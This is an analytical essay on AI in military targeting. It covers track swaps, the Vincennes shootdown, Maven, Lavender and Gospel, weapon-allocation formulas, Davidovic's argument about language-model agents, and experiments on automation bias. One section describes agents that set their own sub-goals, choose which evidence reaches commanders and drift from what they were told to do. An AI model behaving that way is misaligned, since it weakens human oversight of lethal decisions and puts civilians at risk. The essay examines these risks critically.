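A lost track is safer than a swapped one because people can see the gap and repeat the fix step, while a swap gives them no reason to look again. Analysts who follow a swapped track backwards to learn where the launcher came from might also find the tanker's depot instead. Engineers can reduce the risk by having the tracker compare the vehicles' appearance as well as their positions, or keep both possible matches until later readings show which is right. Keeping both matches helps the person in charge only if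 the display shows that two possibilities remain.

Tracking continues during the target step. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides F2T2EA into 28 functions and places "maintain track" inside that step. The track can therefore switch to another vehicle while a lawyer and a commander are still discussing the one that was correctly identified.

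### The USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers can follow many aircraft at once. The official American inquiry report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), found that Aegis had recorded the flight correctly. The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit and transmitted a civilian identification code throughout.

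The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that fighters also used. The crew had about seven minutes from first detecting the airliner to firing.

The first serious mistake by the crew of the Vincennes was to match a transponder code to the wrong aircraft. Ships send out a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the equipment still accepted replies only from the area near the airfield. It then picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the supervisor reported a possible F-14 fighter. A crew member added "F-14" to the track on the ship's large display.

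When the airliner was about 15 miles away, the sailor responsible for the air picture began reporting that it was descending, although the sailor's own console showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. The large display couldn't show live altitude. Captain William Rogers, occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, fired two missiles when the aircraft was about ten miles away.

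The inquiry thought the most likely explanation for the reports of a dive was that the sailor misread the data under stress. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the sailor was sure an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought it possible that the sailor had called out only the range, which was falling from 15 miles towards 9, and that listeners had mistaken the numbers for altitude in thousands of feet.

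The other explanation is that Rogers asked about the airliner using an outdated track number. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474. The system then merged its track with one from a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, and adopted the frigate's number, 4131. The old number went to a U.S. Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. Cox (2018), director of the U.S. Navy's history office, says in *The Fog of War* that Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the jet, which was approaching its carrier.

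Fogarty rejected a track "crossover", by which he meant two aircraft sharing the number 4131 at once. His finding doesn't rule out that someone looked up a number that had been reassigned to another aircraft. His timeline records an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the missiles hit, and getting an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, when its real speed was about 380, so the wrong speed may have come from the reused number.

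It explains the supposed dive less well. The aircraft 110 miles away was at 11,900 feet, while several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800. The airliner had climbed past that height while still more than 25 miles from the ship, and fell back to it only after the missiles hit. The sailor who repeatedly reported a descent also had the right track, 4131, in view. The investigators couldn't recover what Rogers's console had displayed, so the question Cox describes can't be checked against the ship's data. On this evidence, misreading better explains the supposed dive, though the number may have made the dive easier to believe.

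The fix depends on which explanation is right. If the reuse of track numbers was to blame, the software should hold back an old number until nobody is likely to ask for it. If the crew misread the display, the display needs to change. Fogarty recommended putting altitude on the large screen and finding a way to make the reply area follow the selected track.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded U.S. forces in the region, thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have kept its first label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way.

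If Crowe was right, the starting assumption did more harm than either error. At least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area in a single week that July. But of the 150 aircraft that American ships had challenged by radio in the month before the attack, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A crew that took its base rate from those challenges would have concluded that most aircraft in the area were military.

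### Labels without the doubt

Several people suspected that the aircraft was an airliner, but the display, which could label it an F-14, had no way to show their doubts. One man on the Vincennes jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, Commander David Carlson saw that the contact was climbing, showed no sign of a fighter's radar and didn't react when the frigate's own radar locked on to it. He judged it to be civilian but didn't tell the Vincennes, Cox writes, because he assumed that the cruiser had better information.

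After the attack, the Vincennes crew reported that they had shot down an F-14, and Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The assess step began with the same mistake that had led to the engagement.

Modern software can discard uncertainty more quickly and for many more targets. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with a fictional man called Christo, whose phone enters an area under surveillance. A program rates how likely he is to belong to an enemy force from 1 to 10, partly from machine-translated posts and the people he has called. He scores seven, and the system treats everyone at seven or above as a member, despite the doubt that score implies. An analyst who can't read the dialect has three minutes to review the evidence and confirms the rating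 without looking at all of it. The system then produces an intelligence report, which it would not have done for someone who scored six on almost the same evidence, and the unit's command approves the next stage based on that report.

Airwars invented Christo, so the story isn't evidence of how often this happens. But doubt can be lost this way in real software, because every threshold turns a range of scores into a label. People who see the label can judge how uncertain it is only if the software passes that information along too. This applies to the Maven Smart System, which gathers detections and other intelligence on one map, and to Lavender, the Israeli program that reportedly scored people in Gaza. Records can also lose information. Staff reportedly used an outdated file to draw up the coordinates for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

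Johnson and colleagues note that each function in the kill chain can receive uncertain information and add uncertainty of its own. In the launcher example, when two independent sensors both report a launcher, they are right 91 per cent of the time. If the tracker then has a 95 per cent chance of staying on the right vehicle, the chance that the track still leads to a launcher is about 86 per cent. The commander's screen shows the same label, "launcher", whether that chance is 99 per cent, 86 or 18. At 86 per cent, the label is wrong about one time in seven, and so is any estimate of civilian harm that relies on it.

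A better display might also show that the track disappeared for ten seconds under trees and that nobody has confirmed the vehicle's identity since, so the commander could ask for another look. The detector's own score would help less, since the Air Force's program estimated its success at 90 per cent when it was right about a quarter of the time. Its accuracy in tests on similar vehicles in similar weather and terrain would be more useful, if anyone had run them.

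## What changes when software builds and ranks the target list?

When the target step begins, staff have an object with a label and a position. They nominate it (propose it for attack), rank it against other possible targets, and choose a weapon. Decision-support systems, which collect, interpret or rank information for a human decision-maker, now help with each of these jobs. A person still approves the attack, but chooses among options that the software has prepared.

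### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven's detectors are now one input to the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the American military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that U.S. Central Command's version showed data from 179 sources on a single map in 2024.

If a detector finds a launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. The user selects it, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other forces that could attack it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the attack, and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next by hand.

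Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said staff once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that did only the gathering could therefore give people far more time to examine each target, but the published results are about handling more targets with fewer staff.

The best-known result comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It reports that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

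The corps did this in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Its commander judged progress by targeting efficiency. The comparison is good evidence that 20 people can process as many targets as 2,000 once did, but it doesn't show whether they would wrongly attack as few civilians. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the figures it gives are for speed and staffing. Army leaders hoped for 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision.

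American and Israeli forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped the Americans hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was previously possible. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days and another official's estimate that the number of users had doubled since January to over 100,000.

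For most of 2026, Maven's language functions ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can read documents and write answers. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said such models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections and suggest what an enemy intends. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that Maven, using Claude, suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon reportedly also used AI to evaluate whether an attack would be legal.

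Defense One (2026) cautioned that press accounts like these misdescribe Claude's role, since it was only one part of Maven. Other software may have ranked the targets, with Claude putting the ranking into words. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, the BBC's sources said that Claude and other language models received data from satellite images and drone video, helped identify potential targets, and helped staff write one-page reports for their superiors. If a commander reads only that page, information the model left out can't affect the decision.

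The Pentagon stopped using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia took over, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Even if operations continued as before, the new models may make different mistakes, and staff who had learned to spot Claude's errors would have to start again. Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, which works out to about 14 seconds of human work per strike.

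### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Before the Iran war, Israel's military used software in Gaza that proposed targets and rated people as well as objects. Most of what the public knows about it comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, and from the military's replies. The investigations rely largely on unnamed intelligence officers.

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings, including the homes of suspected fighters. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI-based target centre produced 100 a day in 2021. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes one member of the centre as saying "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

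The magazine's sources said that in the wars of 2014 and 2021, the air force ran out of targets with military value within weeks. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, it attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. The Gospel helped end the shortage of targets that had once limited the bombing. But the military had also loosened its rules on which homes it could bomb, so the increase can't be due to the software alone.

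Lavender's developers gave it data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for similar characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) reports that it gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The magazine does not list the characteristics Lavender used, but a book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 describes a similar system and gives examples, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses. Civilians who flee their homes in wartime also change phones and addresses often.

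Officers chose the threshold for treating a person as a target. An officer whom the magazine calls B. said they lowered the threshold for attack when they ran short of targets. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people. B. said that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included civil defence workers labelled as operatives, which would lead the program to classify similar civilians as militants.

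About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The sources said the army then told officers to treat Lavender's selections almost as orders. The remaining check reportedly took about 20 seconds and established only that the target was male.

If one in ten selections was wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 people who were not militants. The true number could well be higher, because the 10 per cent applies only to the threshold at which staff took the sample, and officers sometimes attacked at lower thresholds. At that error rate, the list would also contain 33,300 militants, while Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly every militant in Gaza. It is more likely that the estimate of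 Hamas's size was too low, or that more than 10 per cent of the names on the list at its peak were wrong.

A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted officers when they came home. The military then bombed the house, often at night with the family inside. One officer described adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. The 10 per cent error rate doesn't include tracking errors. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the military then bombed at home. At other times the intended target had left before the bomb fell, and nobody had checked whether he was still there.

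Israel's military, the IDF (2024), calls the central claims "completely false" in a statement updated in October 2026. It describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for analysts to study, and Lavender as a database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Its rules forbid analysts to rely solely on either. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, the military said the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians.

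Both accounts could be partly true, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did during the first weeks of the war. But they conflict over whether the IDF uses AI to identify suspected militants. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet in a recording of a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described rating people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people made the final decisions.

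*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems. The lecture doesn't depend on unnamed sources, so it is strong evidence that the military scored people. The claim that officers barely checked the scores still depends on those sources.

### How a value chosen earlier picks the target

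Once a list exists, software can also work out which weapons to send where. The standard version of this calculation gives every target a value and looks for the plan that leaves the least value standing. It minimises

**the sum, over all targets, of value × chance of survival.**

Suppose a commander has two munitions, each with a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. The first target has a value of 10 and the second a value of 6. A target survives half the time if one munition is sent against it, and a quarter of the time if two are sent and they succeed or fail independently.

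| Plan | Value left if the second target is worth 6 | Value left if it is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One munition to each | 5 + 3 = **8** | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Both to the first target | 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 | 2.5 + 4 = **6.5** |
| Both to the second target | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

With target values of 10 and 6, the software sends one munition to each target. If the second value is 4, it sends both munitions to the first target and none to the second. The plan changes when the second value falls below 5. Sending the second munition to the first target removes another 2.5 points on average, while sending it to the second target removes an average of half that target's value, which is then less than 2.5.

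Whether the people at the second target are attacked therefore depends on a number that someone entered beforehand, perhaps weeks earlier and without this pair of targets in mind. Commanders have always set priorities in advance, but an officer who sees only "send both to target one", without having to compare the two targets, may not know that there was a close alternative. The software could show that the plan would change if the second value rose above 5, so the commander would know which judgement to question.

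The formula also treats every label as certain. Suppose the second target is worth 6 if it is a launcher, but there is an 80 per cent chance that it is. Its average value is then 4.8, and both munitions should go to the first target. Software that leaves out this uncertainty will still attack the second target.

The formula includes civilians only if someone adds them, usually by entering another number. Sources for +972 Magazine's first investigation described a limit called "Collateral Damage 5", which let them attack any home where they expected to kill five civilians or fewer. If the first target in the example had an estimate of six civilian deaths, this limit would rule it out and both munitions would go to the second. If a superior raised the limit to six, the first target would return to the list, although nothing about it had changed. A fixed limit can prevent some attacks, but it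 can't replace the proportionality judgement required for each attack.

CSIS lists some of the factors that Maven's users can compare, but it doesn't give the ranking formula. Any ranking that combines speed, fuel and a target's importance needs a rule for how much each counts. A commander who doesn't know that rule can reject the top option but can't easily tell why it came first.

### Language-model agents

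Lavender and the weapon formula apply thresholds and values that people can inspect, but a language-model agent can adjust its own standards as it works. The agent combines a language model with tools such as databases and sensor controls. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and it plans the steps, carries them out, checks the results and tries again until it rates the goal as met.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) argues that some of these agents would leave later human judgement with little effect. She means agents that manage a battle or combine data from many sensors and reports into one picture. Her main example is Anduril's Lattice program, which already does this work, though she knows of no public evidence that it relies on a language-model agent.

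She says it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents, but she expects their use to grow. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Maven already includes a tool that gives users interactive assistants.

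Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful, and argues that each also takes a judgement away from people. Suppose a commander tells an agent to find missile launchers in a valley.

- **Initiative.** The agent decides whether to send another drone for a closer look, and when to ask a person for help.
- **Interpretation.** Radar puts a truck's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera puts it at 38. The agent decides whether both saw the same truck.
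- **Goal-orientation.** It breaks the order into smaller tasks and changes their priority as the situation develops, so it may end up pursuing something slightly different from what the commander meant.
- **Memory.** It recalls that the shade of trees altered a vehicle's colour on an earlier occasion, and accepts a weaker match this time.

By the time a recommendation reaches the commander, the agent has already decided which evidence to collect, how to interpret it and how much is enough.

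Current diplomatic drafts on autonomous weapons call for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Governments and scholars disagree about what this requires, so Davidovic proposes a minimum: human judgement must help explain and justify why an attack hit one target and not another. The evidence about the targets usually provides most of the explanation. She argues that if a software agent selected and interpreted that evidence, the commander's approval explains very little. She concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage battles when lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future.

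One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She accepts that nobody needs to decide every step, but replies that an agent which sets its own sub-goals and learns from experience can end up so far from what its designers and commander intended that their intentions don't explain the result.

Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She answers that it makes too many decisions too quickly for anyone to follow, so the supervisor would need a second AI system. The person would then be judging whether the software was working properly rather than whether the truck is a launcher. Some of this is already happening. Clubic reports that Palantir has added AI agents to check a stage of the targeting process that it doesn't run itself.

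Armed forces are most likely to object that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

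### Does the argument work?

The prosecutor example shows that a final approval can be sincere and careful but still useless. But the example involves two people, and the problem it describes doesn't depend on a machine. Commanders have long relied on evidence that others selected, since intelligence staff do most of the work of targeting. If relying on such evidence is enough to make a commander's judgement ineffective, then it was ineffective before agents existed.

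Davidovic can reply that the staff were human, so human judgement still explained the attack. That is a good answer for holding someone responsible, but a weaker one for protecting civilians, because a missing report is equally dangerous whether a person or a program left it out. Safety depends on whether anyone can discover that the report is missing.

Software also doesn't have to be an agent to displace human judgement. If +972 Magazine's sources are right, Lavender did so with a score and a threshold. But staff could check several hundred of its selections to estimate how often it was wrong at that threshold. If an agent accepts weaker evidence on Tuesday because of data it processed on Monday, a sample of Monday's selections is a poor guide to Tuesday's errors. The difficulty of estimating an agent's error rate is a better reason to treat agents differently, and it depends less on what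 counts as an explanation.

The prosecutor could also have avoided the mistake if the rules had required the police to hand over everything they had. An armed force could likewise require an agent to list the reports it left out, and could set the standard of evidence in ordinary code that the agent can't alter. Davidovic recommends including parts that no language model interprets. If those parts worked, her conclusion wouldn't apply to some agents. It fits an agent that chooses its own evidence much better than one that summarises a file an analyst has already read.

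*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. It names an earlier article by Davidovic among those that use the term "AI" imprecisely. Her 2026 paper is much more specific, but the term "data fusion" can still cover both kinds of agent.

Safeguards like these work only if people have time to use them. A list of omitted reports is little help to someone who has 14 seconds for each strike. At the pace Sankar describes, Davidovic's conclusion would hold for most agents, including ones that a slower headquarters could supervise.

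She thinks a ban is unrealistic. Instead, she wants governments to stop treating human approval as the main safeguard where it has little effect, to develop better tests, and to limit how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. She thinks human control can still reduce the danger from software that recognises objects for a one-way attack drone.

Davidovic's argument is conceptual, but an armed force could test much of it by giving commanders target files prepared by an agent, some with a visible error and others missing a report that would have ruled the target out. If commanders caught the visible errors but approved the incomplete files, Davidovic would be right that the important decision came earlier, and adding another signature at the end wouldn't help. If they regularly asked for the original reports and found what was missing, their judgement would still have an effect.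 The one-page reports that language models reportedly helped to write during the Iran war would be good material for a first test.

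## Does a person who approves each strike control it?

Approving strikes gives a person control only if they are more likely to refuse when the target is wrong. An officer who approves every proposed strike could stop any of them but never does. If the officer instead rejects one in ten at random, they are as likely to block a correct strike as a mistaken one.

Suppose software mistakes a fuel tanker for a missile launcher and nominates it as a target. To catch the mistake, the officer approving the strike needs time to open the file and look at the images. The officer also needs independent information, meaning evidence that the software hasn't already selected or interpreted. The original video might help, but a summary that calls the vehicle a launcher won't. The officer has to understand the recommendation well enough to know how it could be wrong, for example because the detector often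 confuses launchers with tankers, and must be free to reject it.

In practice, any of these can be missing. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to act on recommendations they can't fully audit. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, warns that software can determine which options reach a commander at all. Relevant facts may also never enter the targeting system. An essay in War on the Rocks presents a hypothetical enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret talks about a ceasefire. An officer who sees only the identification and the damage estimate would probably approve the strike, and the talks would collapse.

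Whether a person is free to refuse a strike depends on the organisation as well as the individual. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that an organisation can use standing procedures to instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Staff would then miss mistakes even if none of them had automation bias. If officers in Gaza did have to treat Lavender's selections almost as orders, their own judgement had little effect on who was targeted.

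### Students, volunteers and bad advice

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, so an operator would need help choosing which one to divert to a new target. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether the computer should recommend a missile. They trained 64 students from a systems engineering class for about an hour and a half, then gave each student two problems on paper. Both listed the missiles, the targets and the time left to redirect each missile. One also used shaded circles to show how well each missile suited the new target, according to a formula. For half of the students, the formula's top recommendation was wrong because it couldn't take separate intelligence into account.

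The students decided faster with recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. Recommendations made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but students who received a wrong one made significantly more mistakes than those who received a correct one. This doesn't prove that the wrong recommendation misled them, because a problem with conflicting intelligence may be harder. Cummings and Guerlain still considered the risk serious enough to leave recommendations out of the next prototype. The computer would work out which missiles could reach the target, a question with a definite answer, and list them all for the operator to choose from.

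*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which one it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, so its advice was worthless. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

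| Participants | First answers correct | Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | Answers correct after the robot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 people at a university | 72% | 58% | 54% |
| 423 people online | 65% | 67% | 41% |

The robot's appearance mattered little. A machine that displayed its verdict in a plain text box changed almost as many minds as a humanlike robot that talked and gestured.

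These figures show how readily people follow a machine's advice when they have little other information. Participants could not look at the symbol again after it disappeared, and they did not learn during the task whether the robot's earlier advice had been right. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. It was reasonable for them to take a second opinion, but they had no way to tell that this one was useless.

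*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI switched to the AI's answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a modest background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

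However, the study's main measure counts switches to correct answers as well as wrong ones, so it shows how much the advice influenced people, not how much harm it did. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

### Do trained people resist it better?

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these trials, and the public did so in 9 per cent. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

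The cadets also responded to how reliable the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when it had "undergone extensive testing and training", but in only 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. The public responded almost equally to both descriptions. The cadets' training may explain why they differed from the public, but the experiment can't prove it, because West Point selects its students and the researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier.

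The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. If it were right, distrust of the machine would be far more common than excessive trust. The figure covers 516 cadet trials, but the cadets had only about 520 easy trials with AI advice altogether, so it seems to include trials in which a cadet kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed, which isn't rejecting advice.

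In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 Australian officer cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol. They watched 12 short films, some with AI-style labels on the people and objects. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a significant difference to whether the cadets fired appropriately.

In one set of films, a person approached with either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. In the researchers' model, cadets watching clear footage had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly when the person held the rifle but only a 32 per cent chance when the person held the camera, so they usually shot a person in military clothing who was holding the camera. Correct labels could have prevented these mistakes, but the cadets made no significant use of them. The labels may have helped more in blurred footage,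 but only 27 cadets saw it, too few to be sure.

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. It involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias.

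Their result is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's. It fits the comments in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, where one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But a lower approval rate doesn't show that people can spot a wrong target. Officers could approve 90 per cent of human proposals and 80 per cent of the software's, and still miss most of the errors in both. A fuller explanation makes the review worse if it raises approval of mistaken and correct strikes alike.

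Evidence from medicine suggests that expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

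Much of the difference between these studies' results may be due to how easily people could check the advice. Holbrook's participants had only their memory, while the West Point cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. The radiologists could see the mammogram, but reading one takes judgement, and they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A commander who receives a one-page report on a target without the original evidence is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants than to that of the cadets.

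Experiments on students and online volunteers can show that a recommendation changes decisions, because researchers can compare similar people with and without it, but they can't show how often trained officers would miss a wrong target. Officers know more about targets and can face punishment for a mistake, which should make them more careful. But they also work long shifts for superiors who want results. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting underwater threats, found that tired people became more confident in their false alarms. Cadets are more like officers than volunteers are, but only four of the 81 Australian cadets reported any combat experience. The cadets in both studies made ten or twelve decisions each, while an officer reviewing targets might make hundreds in a shift.

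### A thousand targets a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Several people can review different targets at once, so the amount of review depends on how many reviewers there are and how long each spends on a target. The War on the Rocks essay treats 86 seconds as the time available for each decision, but that would be true only if one person approved every strike, working around the clock.

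| Time spent on each target | Work for 1,000 targets | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | Less than 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 250 |

Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's selections. At that rate, one person could approve a day's 1,000 targets in under six hours. Spending two hours on each target would take 250 people working eight-hour shifts. A cell of 20, like the one the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, could spend just under ten minutes on each target if its members did nothing else during their shift.

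Ten minutes may be plenty to confirm that a known air-defence site hasn't moved since yesterday, but it is very little time to decide whether a man loading a car is a bomber. More time doesn't guarantee a better answer. The team behind the Kabul strike watched Zemari Ahmadi for eight hours and still mistook him for a bomber.

If 10 per cent of 1,000 nominations are wrong, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the 100 mistakes leave 10, while reviewers who catch 20 per cent leave 80. Officers who did only as well as the very experienced radiologists would leave about 54. That comparison is only illustrative, since mammograms and target files are very different, but no armed force has published a figure for how many mistakes its own reviewers catch.

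Better software doesn't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong nominations and alert reviewers catch 90 of them, leaving 10. An upgrade then cuts the wrong nominations to 20, but the reviewers come to trust the system and catch only four, leaving 16.

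Even perfect review of each strike would not control the total number of strikes. Each reviewer asks whether a particular attack is lawful and worthwhile, and nobody may be asking whether there should be a thousand of them. Shereshevsky argues that armed forces have often held back from lawful targets partly because they couldn't find or attack them all, and that software like the Gospel weakens this limit. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, adds that the international legal test for civilian deaths applies to each strike separately, so there is no legal limit on the total from 1,000 lawful strikes. A commander can set a limit on that total, which officers who approve one file at a time can't do.

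### Could software make review better?

Some supporters of targeting software expect it to improve human judgement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that, ideally, machines would take over technical details and leave people more time for questions such as whether an attack is legal. Retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people.

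Software can also look for reasons not to attack. The War on the Rocks essay proposes a permanent "red team", a program that looks for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation. In the launcher example, it might report that the vehicle had stopped at two petrol stations that morning, which is odd for a launcher but normal for a tanker. In Kabul, it might have listed innocent explanations for the package in Ahmadi's car. No human team could search every record for contradictions for 1,000 targets a day.

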